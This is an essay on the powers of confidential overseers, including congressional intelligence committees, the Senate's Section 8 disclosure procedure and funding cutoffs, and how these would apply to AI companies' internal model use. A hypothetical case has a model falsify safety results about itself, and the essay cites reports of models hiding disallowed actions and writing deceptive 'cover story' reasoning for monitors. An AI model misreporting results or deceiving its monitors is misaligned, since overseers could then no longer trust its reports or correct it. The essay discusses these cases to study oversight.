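# Remedies and halt powers for cleared overseers of secret AI work

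## What a confidential overseer is, and what it could do about a problem

A cleared overseer is a person or body allowed to see secret work in order to check it, on condition of keeping it confidential. The best-known examples in the United States are the House and Senate intelligence committees, whose members learn about spying and covert operations that they may not discuss in public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which companies would share details of their most advanced internal systems with a restricted audience, including cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

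Such an overseer would eventually find something seriously wrong. Its options would then depend on powers that access alone does not give it.

### Models at work before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Internal use, also called internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Besides testing the model, staff have it write code, analyse experiments and help build its successor.

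Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave two reasons to expect developers to use their best models in-house first. One is that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable employees, and a model that can do their job produces better models, so a company that is ahead can pull further ahead. The other is that a company that expects the winner of the race to take most of the market has good reason to stop competitors from using its best system, or even knowing about it. They acknowledged that the public evidence in 2025 was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year.

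A better-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In the model's system card (a published safety assessment), Anthropic reported that it opened an early version to staff on 24 February. The public heard about the model on 7 April, and an outsider who waited for that announcement would have started looking only then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the gap at six weeks or more. Before giving staff access, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure, the first time it had arranged such a check. It also admitted that it found problems in its safety processes after internal use had begun, including oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

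Other models may never get such an announcement. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily used a model it had no plans to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). By November, more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use only (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

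An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The evaluation group METR had argued the same almost two years earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which says that pre-release tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company is using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures, argues that a large gap between public and internal models also makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and react to it.

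Outsiders see little of how AI companies use their models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released product generates user complaints, independent research, press coverage and analysis by rivals who take it apart. Internal use generates none of these, so information comes out only when the company chooses. The internal model may also be riskier than the released one. Companies often keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, for research, and an internal system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must file trial protocols before testing begins. AI regulators need information to know what to ask about, but they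 can get that information only by asking.

A cleared overseer is one way out of that circle. Publishing everything would be another, but there are good reasons for some of the secrecy. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes internal models as crown jewels that adversaries want to steal, and calls for both more outside oversight and better protection against rivals and hackers.

### What the intelligence committees are told, and what silence costs them

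The U.S. Code's *General Congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones still in preparation, and to report illegal activity promptly. Congress borrowed the phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress now takes it to mean that agencies should volunteer complete, timely and detailed accounts, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also requires agencies to hand over material on intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work.

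The agencies owe these duties only as far as "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods allows. But the Act gives officials no authority to refuse on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. The general provisions name no penalty for a President who does not inform the committees, so compliance depends a good deal on willingness. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters on 3 November that sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed, and in some cases temporarily stopped. Their sources were eight current and former officials and people with knowledge of the matter.

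Even a government willing to disclose secret work may tell very few people. For the most sensitive covert actions, the President may notify only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a Congressional Research Service report, records critics' complaint that these members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Since Congress eased the restrictions somewhat in 2010, the President must give written reasons for limiting the notice and, within 180 days, either give the full committees access or explain to all their members why the limit must remain.

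Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, ran into a restriction of this sort in July 2003. After a briefing on a program under which the National Security Agency intercepted, without warrants, international calls and emails of people inside the United States, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). In a longer extract printed by Media Matters (2006), he explained that he was neither a technician nor an attorney, and that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

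Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, did not accept this account. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he was "puzzled" by the letter and by the suggestion that Rockefeller had concerns and could do nothing about them. Roberts had a point about formal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of restricted briefings say that members can take objections to the President or to congressional leaders, and can try to use the budget. But Rockefeller first had to judge the program, and he did not know enough to do so and could not ask the people who might have helped him.

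Members with doubts voiced them only in private until The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. Within about a week, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, a Republican, promised hearings.

### Access, recommendation and compulsion

Access is a right to information. An overseer with the power to recommend can tell the people in charge what they should do, but they can ignore the advice unless the overseer also has the power to compel them. Discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish these, as though anyone senior enough to see secret work must also be able to stop it.

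The congressional intelligence committees have broad access and can recommend whatever they like, but they cannot veto a covert action. In 1980, Senator Howard Baker successfully pressed for a provision that Congress has no power of approval over the start of any particular operation. Under the general oversight provisions, too, an intelligence activity can begin without the committees' approval. Some observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service think a President would still have to think carefully before overriding the objections of the eight congressional leaders. Even if they are right, the strength of that influence varies with the President.

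A right to demand documents is a form of access, however firmly Congress words it, because an agency can hand over every page and carry on as before. The same goes for embedded assessors, the outside evaluators to whom some AI companies give staff-like access by agreement. Working inside the company gives them no authority over what it does.

### Four remedies, and who has to act next

A remedy is anything an overseer can do, or cause others to do, about a problem it has found. The main remedies are disclosure, withholding funds, referral to prosecutors and a halt order. They differ most in what has to happen after the overseer acts.

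Disclosure means telling people outside the cleared circle. The overseer may first need someone's permission. A Senate committee that wants to publish classified information over the President's objection, for instance, must take the matter to the full Senate under the Section 8 procedure, which dates from 1976. More limited disclosure is routine. The law requires each intelligence committee to alert its own chamber, under secrecy rules, to matters that need the chamber's attention. Either way, the activity continues until whoever hears about it acts. That might be voters, a court, a company's customers, or legislators who did not previously know about the activity.

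To withhold funds, an intelligence committee has to persuade the rest of Congress to pass a law, either with the President's signature or over a veto. The agency then has to stop spending. This process can come too late to prevent a covert action from starting, because the CIA usually starts one with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already filled. The committees' leverage comes later, when the agency asks for a refill. The eight leaders would also have to tell their committees enough to explain why the refill should be smaller.

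In a referral, the overseer hands the finding to prosecutors, who decide whether to investigate and bring charges. A court then has to convict. Many dangerous activities are not crimes, so referral cannot address them. Where the secret work is the federal government's own, the prosecutors ordinarily belong to the same executive branch as the people under suspicion. A conviction also punishes past conduct, and the work may continue while the case proceeds.

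A halt order is a binding instruction to stop or restrict an activity, with a penalty for disobedience. Without the penalty, it is only a recommendation. Of the four, only a halt order is aimed directly at the activity. If the overseer has the power to issue one and the recipient disobeys, a court or an enforcement agency has to impose the penalty. An overseer without that power must persuade a regulator, a minister or a judge who has it.

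### Government secrets and company secrets

The intelligence committees oversee a government that classifies its secret work and funds it with public money. Investors and customers fund most of an AI company's internal research, which is usually a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that the owner takes steps to protect.

Nearly everything above works differently when the secret work belongs to a company rather than the government. The duty to inform the congressional intelligence committees covers intelligence activities that a federal agency is responsible for, engages in, or has others carry out on its behalf. That may include a company's work building a surveillance tool for an agency, but not the same company's use of a model to design its next model on its own account. Congress doesn't fund that research, so it can't stop it by cutting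 a budget line, though the government can refuse to buy from the company. The penalties for disclosure also differ. Someone who leaks classified information risks prosecution, while an outsider who breaks a confidentiality agreement with a company mainly risks a lawsuit and the loss of access, though stealing trade secrets can also be a crime.

Government and company secrecy can overlap, since a government may classify work that a company does for it, and the company's researchers and a military customer may use the same model. An overseer would then have to follow two sets of secrecy rules, and might be allowed to see only part of what the model does.

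### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI company lets a cleared overseer examine its internal use of an unreleased model. The model does much of the company's research. It proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and summarises the results for staff. The overseer compares those summaries with the raw logs and finds that the model has falsified safety results, some of them about itself, and that managers relied on the false figures when they gave it wider permissions. The overseer tells the company's leaders, who accept that the figures are wrong but think the danger is small and believe that losing the model for even a few months would put them behind their rivals. They promise to monitor the model more closely but decline to stop using it. No customer has used the model, and nobody outside the company knows about the problem except the overseer, who has promised to keep it secret.

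This goes beyond what developers have reported. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The individual elements of the scenario are closer to what has been reported. Anthropic had already described rare cases in which its models took clearly disallowed actions and, more rarely still, seemed to hide them deliberately. Mills's sources went further, saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes wrote deceptive "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them.

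## Publishing secrets over the President's objection: Senate Resolution 400

On paper, Congress has more power to disclose secrets than any other American overseer of secret work. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which set up the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, lets the Senate publish classified information even after the President has objected in writing. The House adopted a similar rule in 1977. As far as anyone has found, the Senate has never voted under Section 8.

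### From a committee vote to the Senate floor

Any member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can start the procedure by asking for a vote on publishing something the committee holds. The committee must then meet within five days, under the amended text of the resolution reprinted in its *Rules of Procedure for the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2011). A majority decides whether publication would serve the public interest. No member may disclose the information before that vote, or after it except as Section 8 allows.

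After a yes vote the committee can usually publish at once. But if the executive branch supplied the information, and it is classified, and the executive branch has asked the committee to keep it secret, the committee must notify and consult the Senate majority and minority leaders before it tells the President. Bill Frist, then majority leader, proposed this step in October 2004, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record. It was part of *S.Res.445*, a package of changes to intelligence oversight. According to *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a 2014 post on Point of Order, a blog about the law of Congress, the aim was presumably to let the leaders settle a dispute before the President got formal notice.

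The President then has five days. If he does nothing, the committee may publish. To stop it, he must object personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest is "of such gravity that it outweighs any public interest in the disclosure."

*To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a legislative history (Raiford, 1976), describes how senators argued over nearly every word of that sentence. Senator Alan Cranston added "personally" so that no official could object without the President's knowledge. The draft required a "vital" threat until Senator Robert Griffin read a dictionary definition of the word and asked whether the life of the nation had to be at stake.

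Once the President has objected, the committee can't publish on its own authority. A majority of the committee, or the two Senate leaders jointly, may refer the question to the full Senate. If the committee votes to refer it, the chairman must report the matter by the Senate's next session day. The Senate goes into closed session on the fourth session day after the report, or sooner if both leaders agree. Senators may debate in secret until the end of the ninth session day after the report or, if the leaders chose an earlier start, until the end of the fifth day after that start.

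The Senate must then vote immediately, in public, without further debate and without revealing what the information is. It can order the committee to publish all or part of the material, forbid it to do so, or send the question back to the committee for a final decision. The last option would let a cautious Senate allow publication without ordering it.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
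| Committee votes after a member's request | Same day | 5 days |
| Committee consults the leaders and notifies the President | Same day | No limit |
| President objects | Same day | 5 days |
| Committee refers the question to the Senate | Same day | No limit |
| Chairman reports it to the Senate | Same day | Next session day |
| Senate meets in secret, then votes | Same day if both leaders agree; otherwise 4 session days after the report | 9 session days after the report |

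In theory, the Senate could finish in a day if its leaders agree to hurry. Otherwise, the vote comes between four and ten session days after the committee refers the question. A senator may also ask the Senate to reconsider a vote to publish, which under the Senate's standing rules can add two more session days. At four session days a week, ten session days take two and a half weeks, and a summer recess would add about a month.

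The stages without a deadline matter more. The committee can consult the leaders for as long as it likes, and it can drop the question after an objection. If the Senate sends the question back, the committee has no deadline for deciding.

### Penalties, and the House version

The intelligence committee's current rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), permit public disclosure of classified information only through Section 8. A breach can be referred to the Senate's ethics committee, which must investigate unauthorized disclosures. For a significant breach by a senator, it can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. A staff member could face dismissal or punishment for contempt. The Senate decides whether to impose the penalty, and the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote to expel a senator.

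Neither the Senate nor any of its committees requires senators to swear an oath of secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). House members must swear one before they see classified information. Staff in both chambers are more exposed to punishment than members, and the Senate's security office can refer an employee's intentional violation to the Justice Department.

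The Senate ban that the ethics committee enforces under Section 8 covers information about "lawful intelligence activities", so, read literally, it would not protect an illegal program. But a senator who relied on that reading would risk colleagues disagreeing that the program was illegal, and would still have broken the separate rule against disclosing anything before a committee vote.

The House procedure is in clause 11(g) of House Rule X. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes a process similar to the Senate's, in which the committee votes on whether disclosure would serve the public interest, notifies the President, and allows five days for a written objection with reasons. The committee may then refer the matter to the full House with a recommendation. If the House does not approve it, the matter returns to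 the committee for further review.

### Why the Senate wrote the rule

In 1975 congressional committees had no settled procedure for publishing secrets, and two of them published over the administration's protests. A Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies. In November it revealed that three telegraph companies had for decades secretly given the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of private telegrams. Later that month it published a report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, although President Gerald Ford had asked it not to. The Senate had discussed the report in closed session but taken no vote, so the committee went ahead. Church later told the Senate that the committee and the administration had settled almost all their disagreements over disclosure, and he named the assassination report as one of the exceptions.

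Otis Pike's parallel committee in the House had more trouble. In September 1975 it published a summary of intelligence on the 1973 Middle East war that included four words about Egypt's communications security. Officials said the phrase revealed American eavesdropping. Ford stopped giving the committee classified documents until it accepted a procedure that let him object to future releases. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's final report unless the President cleared it. Someone leaked the report anyway, and *The Village Voice* printed much of it in February.

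Opponents of a new oversight committee could also point to the death of Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, whom gunmen had killed in December 1975. When Senator Milton Young brought up Welch's exposure in the 1976 debate, Senator Walter Mondale replied that the Church Committee had never had Welch's name and had deliberately avoided asking for the names of officers abroad. Senator Lowell Weicker added that a foreign periodical had published Welch's name. Young still thought a large committee with 60 or 70 staff was bound to leak.

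As Raiford recounts, the disclosure power was almost dropped before the final vote. The Government Operations Committee approved it 12 to 0 in February 1976, but the Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to report a weaker version without it. A compromise restored the power and made the full Senate the judge of any dispute. The Senate passed the resolution 72 to 22 on 19 May.

James Abourezk, a Democrat from South Dakota, thought the compromise conceded far too much. Presidents had created the classification system by executive order without asking Congress, and he objected to the Senate binding itself to it. He was angrier that the President, by signing a letter, could take a decision away from a committee that knew the subject and give it to a chamber that mostly didn't. He pointed out that the members who had blocked the Pike report had not read it. He also thought a President with this power would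 have less reason to negotiate.

His amendment would have let the committee publish despite the President's objection, unless five of its members asked for a vote of the full Senate. Abraham Ribicoff, who was managing the bill, acknowledged that his own committee had first proposed this in almost the same words, but he opposed the amendment to protect the compromise. Charles Percy warned that it would wreck cooperation with the intelligence agencies. The Senate set the amendment aside by 77 to 13.

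Howard Baker argued for the compromise, although he would have preferred no limit on the Senate's debate. He thought that if two branches of government disagreed about a secret, the whole Senate should decide, not "a mere committee". Other senators were concerned about the committee's access to information. William Roth argued that the executive branch would share what the committee needed only if it believed senators would discipline themselves.

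Later events have given Roth some support. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, worried that the rule might conflict with his legal duty to protect sources and methods. But Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate’s Authority to Release Classified Information* reports that no administration is known to have contested the Senate's authority. In 1978 President Carter ordered the agencies to keep both intelligence committees fully and currently informed. In the blog's interpretation, the executive branch preferred Section 8 to the earlier practice, in which a single committee could publish whatever it wanted.

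### Disputes that never reached the floor

Section 8 requires the Senate to vote in public, so a vote would be hard to miss. An investigation by the McClatchy news bureau, carried in the Anchorage Daily News in August 2013, found no use of the provision in nearly four decades. A year later, Point of Order reported no known Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's guide, updated in December 2025, cites a law and an executive order that opened records on the September 11 attacks, but no release under Section 8. No Senate vote has surfaced in 2026 either. A failed vote inside the committee, however, could have stayed secret.

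One of the earlier disputes concerned the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. In July 2003 Senator Bob Graham, who had helped lead the inquiry and had chaired the committee until that January, asked the committee to publish parts of it. One section concerned support that the hijackers had received inside the United States. In September Roberts and Rockefeller, the committee's two leaders, refused without holding a vote, writing that publication could harm counterterrorism work. The government released the section in 2016 with some passages blacked out.

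**NSA phone records, 2013.** For two years Senator Ron Wyden had tried to start a public debate about the NSA's mass collection of Americans' telephone records, without being able to say what the NSA was doing. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, made the program public in June 2013 by leaking a secret court order. As a committee member, Wyden could have forced a Section 8 vote within five days. But when McClatchy asked him about the provision, he said he hadn't known it existed, and his Republican colleague Tom Coburn hadn't known either.

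He would probably have lost. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, and its senior Republican both defended the program after the leak. Section 8 gives an outvoted minority no appeal, so it can at most take its worries to other senators in secret. Ribicoff had assured the Senate in 1976 that any two senators could still force a closed session under the ordinary rules. Democrats did this in November 2005 to complain about a stalled inquiry into pre-war intelligence on Iraq. The public learned of their complaint but not the contents of the intelligence.

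**CIA interrogation, 2014.** In this case Feinstein had the votes. The committee had spent $40 million on a report of about 6,000 pages on the CIA's secret prisons and brutal interrogations, and had approved it by 9 to 6 in December 2012. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to send the summary and findings to President Obama for declassification. Its staff confirmed at the time that the committee had not invoked Section 8. The administration returned the document in August with cuts that Feinstein said removed or obscured key facts. Months of bargaining followed, during a feud between the committee and the CIA that also led to criminal referrals. The committee published the summary in December, still with redactions, a few weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate.

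Point of Order's *SSCI’s Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate’s Prerogatives* argues that this gave up the decision that Section 8 reserves for the Senate. The White House and the CIA had had the report since December 2012, so nobody could have accused the committee of rushing. The post also questions whether any report would justify using the rule if this one didn't, since Feinstein herself had called it the committee's most important work. Marty Lederman, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, was more sympathetic to the committee. He saw Section 8 as a last resort for an impasse and thought it reasonable to ask for the President's view first.

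The outcome gives Lederman some support, because the public did get a damning account of the program. But the account came out two years after the committee approved the report, whereas a contested Section 8 vote would take a few weeks. The President's staff also got to decide which words senators could print.

**The Nunes memo, 2018.** The House Intelligence Committee has used the House rule at least once. In January 2018 its Republican majority voted to publish a classified memo by the staff of its chairman, Devin Nunes. The memo accused the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading a court to obtain warrants against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI said publicly that it had grave concerns about the memo's accuracy. Trump did not object. He declassified the memo on 2 February, four days after the vote, and the committee published it the same day.

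A week later his White House declined to clear the Democrats' reply, even though the committee had voted unanimously to release it. The committee did not take the dispute to the full House, and published a redacted version later that month.

The two memos are weak evidence that the rule is effective. It worked quickly when the President wanted the information released and the agencies didn't, but the committee negotiated when the President himself objected.

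### Why nobody uses it

Point of Order suggests that the elaborate steps may partly explain why the procedure has not been used. They can't be a large part of the reason, because in 2013 and 2014 the committee never took the first step, which requires only a meeting and a majority. Feinstein had a majority for publication but chose a slower route.

Ignorance of Section 8 explains a little more, at least in Wyden's case. It is a less plausible explanation for the committee, whose rules mention Section 8 repeatedly and whose staff could tell Lederman exactly which procedure they had not used.

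Another possibility is that the power works without anyone using it. Kate Martin, of the Center for National Security Studies, told McClatchy that it was one of the tools Congress has when it negotiates over releases. Point of Order similarly argues that the procedure's design gives both sides reason to settle, because the President would rather not sign a public objection and the committee would rather not fight on the Senate floor. This is plausible, and hard to disprove, since a successful threat leaves little trace. But the agencies have to believe that the committee might carry out the threat. Martin thought the committee had failed to remind them of the power over the previous decade, and Feinstein is not known to have raised it publicly in 2014.

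Deference fits the known cases better. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told McClatchy that Congress had been "far too deferential" in letting the President control classification. Graham said much the same about the refusal he received in 2003. Some of this deference may be prudence. The committee depends on the agencies for nearly everything it knows, and Ford's treatment of the Pike Committee showed how quickly the documents can stop. The slowdown in intelligence sharing that Reuters reported in November 2026 shows that agencies can withhold information without formally announcing it.

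Senators also have reason to fear blame for publishing. If an informant dies as a result, their votes are on the public record, but if they keep quiet about an abuse, few people will ever know they had a choice. Point of Order speculates that Feinstein may have wanted to avoid that responsibility, or to avoid putting a President of her own party in a difficult position, though there is no direct evidence for either motive. The incentive to avoid blame applies to every member of the committee, and simplifying the procedure would not remove it.

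### One senator speaking alone

A senator who can't win a committee vote can instead rely on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The leading case on secrets is the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Gravel v. United States*.

In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a late-night meeting of his Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to release them as a book. A grand jury investigating the leak summoned one of his aides.

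The Court held that neither Gravel nor the aide had to answer for what happened at the meeting, since an aide helping with a legislative act shares the senator's protection. But the Clause did not cover the deal with Beacon Press, because it was not part of the Senate's work. The grand jury could also ask the aide how Gravel had obtained the papers, so long as the questions didn't touch on legislative acts. The Clause therefore protects a senator from prosecution for reading a secret into the record, but not for handing the same pages to a reporter.

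The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect senators from discipline by the Senate. Walter Huddleston, who helped write the penalties in Section 8, told his colleagues in 1976 that the framers had meant to prevent intimidation by Presidents and judges, and had left each chamber free to discipline its own members. A senator on the intelligence committee who disclosed secrets as Gravel did could lose the committee seat and the access that comes with it, so an overseer can probably use this power only once.

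Only members of Congress and their aides have this power. An embedded assessor at an AI company or an official at a regulator has no such immunity.

### If the secret belongs to an AI company

Suppose the committee learned of the falsified safety results in the earlier hypothetical, perhaps because an intelligence agency used the same model or the company volunteered them.

The committee could then publish the company's secrets more easily than the CIA's. The President can object only to the release of classified information that the executive branch supplied. An AI company's training methods are usually unclassified, and in this case the company would have supplied them. The committee could publish them after a single vote that disclosure served the public interest. Section 8 gives the company no notice period and no right to object, and the full Senate would not take part in the decision.

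Other rules give companies some protection, though not much. The intelligence committee's rules, as printed in the Congressional Record, bar members and staff from giving "committee sensitive" material, which can include unclassified documents, to outsiders without approval from the chairman and vice chairman. The Senate's standing rules also let a committee close a meeting to protect trade secrets that the government obtained in confidence, if disclosure would unduly harm the company's competitive position. But these rules mainly restrain individual members and keep hearings private, and they don't stop a committee that has decided to publish. The intelligence committee is not unusual in this. Another Senate committee's rules, printed in the same issue of the Congressional Record, let a majority of its members make confidential testimony public.

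If the government classifies the work, however, the committee would have to follow the full procedure before publishing anything that an agency had supplied. Classified information that came straight from the company seems to fall outside the objection procedure, because the executive branch did not submit it. The White House would surely dispute that reading, and the resolution's drafters probably never considered the case in 1976.

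An easy power to publish may also make companies less willing to talk. They have no duty to tell the committee about their own research, so after one damaging disclosure they might share only what a subpoena compelled. Roth's argument about self-discipline applies more strongly here. An overseer of AI companies might need a waiting period like the President's five days, a chance for the company to explain what publication would reveal, and someone other than the company to rule on the objection.

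### What publication could give away

Publishing some technical details would do real damage. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work. An account of how a model got around its monitoring could help others defeat similar monitoring, and the results of tests for dangerous biological knowledge might show which requests elicit it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would give away the model itself. Publication can't be undone, whereas a court can lift a mistaken halt order.

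The overseer in the hypothetical case would not need to publish any of it. The public could learn that a model had falsified safety results, that managers had relied on them, and that the company had kept using the model after finding out. Those facts reveal very little about how to build such a model. Section 8 allows this selective disclosure, since the Senate may approve publication of "all or any portion" of the material.

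Choosing which portion to publish takes expertise, however. Huddleston warned in 1976 that a quick reading may not show what a specialist could work out from a document, and that even its presentation can hint at the source, and the Pike Committee got into trouble over just four words. Senators deciding what to publish about a frontier model would need staff who could spot a similarly revealing phrase in a training log and who did not work for the company that wanted it kept secret.

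## Cutting off the money: from the Boland Amendments to AI contracts

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated by law. Congress can therefore cut off a secret program's funding without disclosing the program or persuading its managers that anything is wrong.

### Spending rules for secret programs

Congress usually funds a program through two laws. An authorization law permits the program and caps its cost, and an appropriations law supplies the money. Many civilian programs run for years on appropriations without a current authorization. Since 1985, however, the law has let intelligence agencies spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized the money for that activity. The main exceptions are the CIA's contingency reserve and money that an agency moves to a more urgent activity after notifying the committees.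 The same law forbids spending on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds.

This means an agency can't spend money on an intelligence activity that Congress never mentioned, whereas elsewhere in government an agency with a large general appropriation often can. In practice, the test is lenient. An activity passes if the agency named it and its cost in a formal budget request and Congress then authorized and appropriated the money. When Congress fails to pass an intelligence authorization law, as happened for four fiscal years in a row from 2006, the appropriations law can declare the money authorized, and the intelligence committees lose much of their influence.

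Congress directs money for secret programs through the classified annex, the secret part of a budget or authorization law. The public text may do little more than refer to it. Congress can use the annex to cut a program's budget, attach conditions or remove the program. The amounts bind the agencies because the public law incorporates them. The committees' written explanations and instructions generally don't have the same force, but agencies seldom ignore them because they need money the next year.

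Agencies also need to move money during the year. For intelligence activities, the law requires them to notify the committees but not to get their consent. By custom, they usually wait for a reply, and an objection usually delays the transfer. In June 2013, for example, the Obama administration decided to arm Syrian rebels through the CIA. The intelligence committees delayed the plan for several weeks because members feared the weapons would reach jihadist groups. They allowed it to proceed in July, with reservations.

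### Why a committee's refusal isn't binding

The Syrian objection had no legal force. The Supreme Court had settled that point in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation. Congress had let the Attorney General suspend deportations but had also let either chamber reverse a suspension by a simple vote. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa and won a suspension from an immigration judge. In December 1975 the House reversed it, along with five others, without a recorded vote.

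The Court ruled for Chadha because the House's vote had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. That made the vote legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the President. If a whole chamber can't skip those steps, neither can one of its committees. Justice Byron White, dissenting, complained that the decision undermined nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

A binding cutoff therefore requires a law. If the President vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override. But if the cutoff is part of the military budget, a President will hesitate to veto the entire budget to save one program.

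Congressional committees kept approving and refusing agency actions after *Chadha*. In 1984 President Reagan announced that he would ignore a requirement that NASA get committee approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee offered to repeal the requirement along with NASA's permission to exceed the limits, which would have forced NASA to seek a new law each time. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees suggesting that they take the limits out of the statute, and promised not to exceed them without the committees' approval. This arrangement preserved both NASA's flexibility and the committees' control. Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers at the Library of Congress, counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes in the two decades after *Chadha*.

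These arrangements last only while the agency values the committee's goodwill more than whatever it wants to do. In March 2019 two House committees refused to approve the Pentagon's transfer of $1 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway.

### The Boland Amendments: money from somewhere else

Even a legally binding funding cutoff may fail. In the early 1980s, the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, first restricted this support in a classified annex. In December 1982, another member proposed a complete public ban. Boland publicly offered his own wording as a milder alternative, and the House approved it 411 to 0. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" the Nicaraguan government.

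The administration replied that its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The Contras plainly wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government, but whether the funding was legal depended on why the Americans were paying them, so the support continued. A year later, Congress capped it at $24 million. In spring 1984, the public learned that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours.

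The October 1984 amendment was much tighter. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other US "agency or entity" involved in intelligence activities from directly or indirectly supporting military operations in Nicaragua. It prohibited any spending that would have that effect, whatever its purpose.

Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President, kept the Contras supplied with money that Congress had not appropriated. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, private donors also contributed, and at least $3.8 million came from the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer for a White House oversight board supplied an opinion that the ban didn't apply to the council's staff.

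Congress asked questions after press reports in the summer of 1985, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured committee chairmen in writing that his staff had obeyed the law. In August 1986 Oliver North, the staff member running the operation, gave members of the House Intelligence Committee a similar assurance in person, and they dropped the matter. Two months later Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a surviving American crewman. In November a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales to Iran, and Justice Department officials searching North's files found a memo about the diverted profits. Prosecutors later brought several participants to trial.

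The cutoff had some value because it left a large CIA program to a few officials who had to beg for money, and it allowed Congress to call their actions a violation. But the committees were watching the Treasury's money, and the evasion didn't use any, so an overseer checking only the agency's accounts could have found nothing wrong. In 1991 Congress closed part of the gap by requiring intelligence agencies to report activities paid for with non-appropriated money. That requirement still depends on honest reporting by the agencies, which had failed before.

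### Total Information Awareness: the part that Congress kept

Congress helped the next program survive. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools for finding signs of terrorist planning in huge collections of records, possibly including travel and credit card purchases. The program's director was John Poindexter, who had been Reagan's national security adviser when profits from arms sales to Iran went to the Contras. The public learned of the program that November, and many people hated it. Early in 2003 Congress barred its use on Americans without specific permission. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but the new name did little to reduce opposition.

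The defence appropriations law of September 2003 ended funding for the program and any successor, including the components DARPA had developed. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, as described in the classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens.

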